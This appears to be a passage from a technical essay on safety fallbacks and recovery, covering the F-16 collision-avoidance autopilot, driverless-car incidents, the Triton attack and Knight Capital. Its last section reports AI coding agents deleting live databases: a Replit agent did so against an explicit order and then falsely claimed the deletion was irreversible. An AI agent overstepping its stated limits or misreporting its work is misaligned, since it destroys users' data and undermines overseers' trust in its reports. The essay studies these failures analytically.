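| Compensating actions | effects that someone can offset | messages already read, refunds refused, unlogged actions |

The utility needs several of these together, and their order matters. It should suspend the agent's permission to pay before restoring anything, since the agent may resume in the middle of a payment. Next, it should compare the bank's records with the agent's log and settle any differences, because the bank's records are the only ones the rollback can't change. It can then restore the agent from a protected backup and cancel all approvals in it. A clerk can pay urgent invoices in the meantime. The agent can go back to reading invoices first and regain permission to pay them later, with a new approval for each payment.

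## What aircraft, vehicles and incident reports show

Some parts of the fallback sequence have been in daily use for years. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. The pilot is the primary controller, and the fallback is an autopilot that performs a single maneuver, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up.

### Pulling up at the last moment

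On May 5, 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted "recover" over the radio. At about the third call, the autopilot took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

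The student woke up during the recovery. In an interview for Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student remembered a second of confusion, then the ground coming up very fast, then pulling on the controls. By then the autopilot had begun to roll the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the rescue as a joint effort, because the pilot pulled harder than the autopilot alone would have. A strict Simplex switch disconnects the primary controller, so it would have discarded the pilot's input.

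The monitor works much like the decision module in the Black-Box Simplex architecture. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a profile of the terrain ahead, taken from a stored map. The recovery starts as soon as the path comes within an error buffer of the terrain profile.

A fixed trigger height would not work, because the height needed for recovery depends on speed and dive angle. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 meters per second loses about 450 meters in a steady 5-G pull. It falls another 177 meters for every second it spends rolling upright first. At half the speed, it loses only about 113 meters in the pull.

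The developers of Auto GCAS had to find out how late it could trigger, as well as how early it had to, because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a hard recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground. In the example dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 265 meters of height, and errors in the map and the predicted path have to fit within that margin.

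The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The autopilot must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

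Control returns to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain. This rule depends only on the aircraft's state, so the pilot may still be unconscious when control returns. The rule is acceptable because the monitor stays active and can start another recovery if the aircraft dives again. The maneuver also takes only seconds, so returning control too early does much less harm than it would with an agent that makes payments.

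The F-16's fallback is safe in the situations where it takes over, a requirement that most of the later cases fail. Its developers achieved this partly by listing the situations in which it must do nothing. There is less evidence about its integrity. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for broken components and implausible data, but a terrain map altered by an attacker might pass both. The attested baseline should therefore include the map as well as the code.

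### Counting rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave the same numbers as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* puts the count at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a rescue in July 2020. Either rescues have become rare since then or the public figures are out of date.

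A count of rescues doesn't show how often the system works, because it leaves out failures. If the system had also failed three times in service, 12 rescues would mean it worked in 80% of emergencies. Some of the rescued pilots might also have recovered in time without it.

According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If emergencies in service resembled the tests, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2%. But the testers planned those dives, and real dives can begin in states that nobody thought to test.

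The change in the number of crashes would be better evidence, because it includes the system's failures. Ground collisions used to cause about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot who worked on the technology at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" the problem for the newer F-16s that carry it. This is one insider's judgment, but it is about crashes. The US Navy also considers the evidence good enough to start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

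Few other fallbacks have records even as good as the F-16's. The aircraft stores data about every automatic recovery, and the pilot will almost certainly notice one. But when a pump's fallback prevents a flood, there is no incident to report.

Castrejon describes two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, which experimental learned programs may fly only within limits narrower than the aircraft could tolerate. When a program leaves those limits, a human pilot takes over. This works because the pilot is on board and paying attention, whereas a driverless car may have no one on board who can take over.

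### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

When a driverless car can't continue, its fallback is usually to stop in its lane or pull over. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with her still underneath. According to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour.

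Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. They reported in January 2024 that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, to which it normally responded by moving the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash.

The fallback failed the requirement that it be safe in context. Attestation would have passed, because nobody had tampered with the software. Pulling over is a good response to a flat tire, but a car that moves after a collision has to detect what is in front of it and underneath it. In the terms used for proofs, the system entered its fallback from a state that the fallback could not handle. The choice between stopping and pulling over also relied on the component that had just failed, the car's perception system, which had perceived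 the crash incorrectly.

Following a rule such as "after any contact with a person or an unknown object, stay still until someone has looked" requires much less information. The drawback is that a car stopped in a live lane may cause a second crash. In this case, though, the car had already stopped, and there was then time to ask a person.

Ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A closed-track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the fault in an afternoon, if someone had thought to test that case.

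Cruise's first crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for the omission. The reports described a car hitting a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path, so readers would have had no reason to examine the fallback. Incident data can therefore be misleading about what happens during a fallback.

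### Cars waiting for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained the cause in a statement three days after the outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

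Such backlogs grow quickly. Suppose 20 employees each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, there is almost no waiting. If they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer, blocking the road.

Here too the fallback was unsafe in context, although for a different reason from the Cruise crash. One stopped car waiting for advice is a minor nuisance, but dozens of them during a blackout can block buses and fire engines. The blackout caused so many cars to need advice that it used up the available help. A proof or test that considers one car at a time would not show this danger, because it came from many cars falling back for the same reason at the same moment.

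Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes a check the company had introduced as a precaution. A second remedy would be a fallback that doesn't need an answer, such as moving to the curb if none arrives within two minutes. Such a rule would have to exclude situations like the Cruise crash.

Waymo published the figure of 7,000 signals because it needed to put the failures in proportion. On an ordinary day, nobody outside the company would have learned how often its cars requested help and received it in time, because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes but not stops that end well.

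### Off the freeway for the second time in a year

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". In another incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

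The problem here seems to have come before the fallback. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not stop, even if it is able to stop safely. In practice, the cars were not authorized to drive in construction zones, but their monitors apparently did not recognize every zone. The regulator ended up acting as a much slower monitor, responding after a series of incidents.

The DMV's response resembles the ladder of authority levels in *GATE-DT* in that it removed only the permission that had caused the trouble. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists on board. A specialist in the car can act as the fallback while the company collects evidence for a return.

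Waymo had already halted its freeway rides once that year over safety problems, and then resumed them. If construction zones caused both halts, Waymo restored the cars' authority to drive on freeways too early, before it had removed the cause, but if the causes were different, resuming may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Either way, when a fault appears only at certain roadworks, a period of normal driving is weak evidence that it is gone.

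### Rules for switching automation back on

The most specific rule on reactivation is in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a lane on motorways. If the driver has not responded ten seconds after the car asks them to take over, the car may begin a minimum risk maneuver, slowing down and stopping. The system must then switch off, and the driver can reactivate it only after turning the engine off and on.

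Activation then requires a deliberate action by the driver, and several conditions have to hold:

- the driver is in the driver's seat, with the seat belt fastened, and able to take over;
- the system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects its operation;
- the data recorder is working;
- the weather and the road are within the system's limits, and the road has a physical barrier against oncoming traffic and is closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

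This is a latched fallback with a manual reset. The restart clears temporary errors and prevents the car from setting off again by itself, which the Cruise car did. But a driver can meet all the conditions within a minute of stopping on the shoulder, without learning why the car stopped. The regulation does not require a diagnosis or a fresh comparison of the software with a reference value at this point. A companion regulation, No. 156, provides protection earlier by requiring manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates.

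The United States has no equivalent federal rule. NHTSA can demand a recall, after which the manufacturer must repair the defect, and states decide who may operate driverless cars. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it set no end date and said it would reinstate them only once it was satisfied that the company had met its requirements. The whole fleet's return therefore depended on evidence about the cause. Cruise never met the requirements, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

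The two kinds of rule complement each other, because a driver can't investigate a software fault at the roadside and a regulator can't inspect every car that stops. Neither the UN conditions nor the Californian procedure specifies how much evidence is enough before a car with nobody on board may resume after an ordinary stop, so the manufacturer decides.

### An intruder in the safety system

A chemical plant usually has two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and a separate safety system shuts it down if pressure or temperature exceeds a limit. In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware known as Triton. The US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian research institute in an indictment unsealed in 2022. It said the malware was designed to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be running normally.

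The intruders first gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The malware then added its own code to the controllers' memory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that this code would have let the intruders read and change the memory and run further programs. Each controller has a physical key switch that permits changes when it is in the programming position. The malware could add its code only with the key in that position, but the code then worked with the key in any position.

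The safety controllers failed the integrity requirement. They had the right program when the plant approved them, and their ability to shut down the process was never in doubt. But an exposed computer could reach them, so a fallback meant to be independent shared a path with the systems it protected against. The key switch offered simple protection, but the plant did not use it. Measured boot would have missed the change to the program because the change came after startup.

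The intruders were discovered because their malware accidentally caused a mismatch between the controllers' redundant processors, which compare their results. The controllers then went to their safe state, which shut down the plant. Designers include the comparison between processors to catch hardware faults, and it might not have caught an attacker who changed all the processors consistently.

The plant shut down this way twice, in June and August. Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the investigation, said in a 2019 talk that the first shutdown had looked like an equipment fault. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network, so the return failed as well. The controller had stopped the plant just as a faulty one would, and the engineers had no routine check that could distinguish tampering from a broken part.

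The case also gives unusual evidence about stopping as a fallback. The second line of defense, a plain shutdown on any internal disagreement, was simpler than the safety program it protected, and it worked twice against an attack that its designers probably never considered. But shutting down was expensive, and the first shutdown gave the plant only two months.

### A rollback that started an old program

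On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The account below comes from the order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm in October 2013.

Knight had added code to its order router for a new program for retail customers. Orders for the program carried a marker that, years earlier, had started a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders without end if activated.

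The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server then handled orders differently from the other seven.

| Code on the server | Order without the marker | Order with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| New | ordinary handling | new retail program |
| Old | ordinary handling | Power Peg |

When the market opened, the eighth server began buying and selling without limit. Knight's staff did not know the cause, and one of their attempted fixes was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This put all eight in the bottom row of the table. The marked orders kept arriving, and now every server that received one started Power Peg.

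The old code was genuine, and its hash would have matched. It had run safely for years, but only because nobody sent it the marker, and now the input had changed. To go back to the previous version, Knight would have had to restore the code and stop the marked orders at the same time. The restored baseline failed because it covered the software but not the conditions under which it had been safe. Storing those conditions next to the reference value would have helped only if somebody still remembered what the marker used to do.

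Knight also had information that could have triggered an earlier stop. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also written down an authority bound without building a monitor to enforce it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the firm ended up with positions worth several billion dollars.

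The SEC criticized Knight for leaving its technicians to look for the cause while the router was still trading. Disconnecting the router first would have left customers waiting, but for a trading firm that is a small harm compared with letting the router keep trading. Disconnecting before diagnosing matters more than diagnosing well, because with the servers disconnected, the mistaken rollback would have done no damage and a test order would have exposed it.

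### Agents that deleted databases

No regulator has published an investigation of this kind for AI agents, so the evidence comes mostly from the people affected. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

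The agent had full write access to that database because the platform did not separate the development copy from the production copy. The order to change nothing stated a limit on the agent's authority, but it was only a sentence in the conversation, and nothing outside the language model enforced it.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. The baseline was intact and out of the agent's reach, so the fallback's integrity and safety had both held. The primary controller's false report about its own fallback nearly prevented the recovery. An operator should find out from another source whether a fallback works, preferably before an emergency. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live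 ones and offer a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The second case went worse. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers to match a written description and lists everything it has built in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that record, Terraform began to build duplicates of what already existed.

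Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and supplied the state file from the old computer. The agent replaced the current state file with this one and then ran the command that deletes everything listed in the file. The old file listed the live course platform, so the command removed its servers, the database with two and a half years of course work, and the database's automatic backups.

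The agent had permission to delete anything in the account, and Grigorev, who was watching, thought the command sounded reasonable. As at Knight, the restored item was genuine and unaltered but wrong for the task. The baseline's integrity also failed because the same command could reach the backups, as the experiments with separate backup accounts would predict. Amazon had another copy that the customer couldn't see, and its support staff restored the database after about a day, but few operators can count on this.

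Both cases became public because the owner of the data chose to write about them. Other owners have surely kept quiet about similar failures, and nobody has a reason to write about an agent that makes a mistake and rolls it back correctly. The two accounts can show how a recovery fails, but not how often this happens or why the language model issued the command it did in either case.

After the incident, Grigorev protected the database against deletion, kept backups outside Terraform's control and began running destructive commands himself. He also set up a job that restores the latest backup to a new database every night and checks that it can be read. Unlike the incident reports, this job records successes as well as failures, so it would provide the missing failure rate. A year without a failure would put the rate for such restores below about 1%, though the test does not cover an attack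 or a badly chosen backup.
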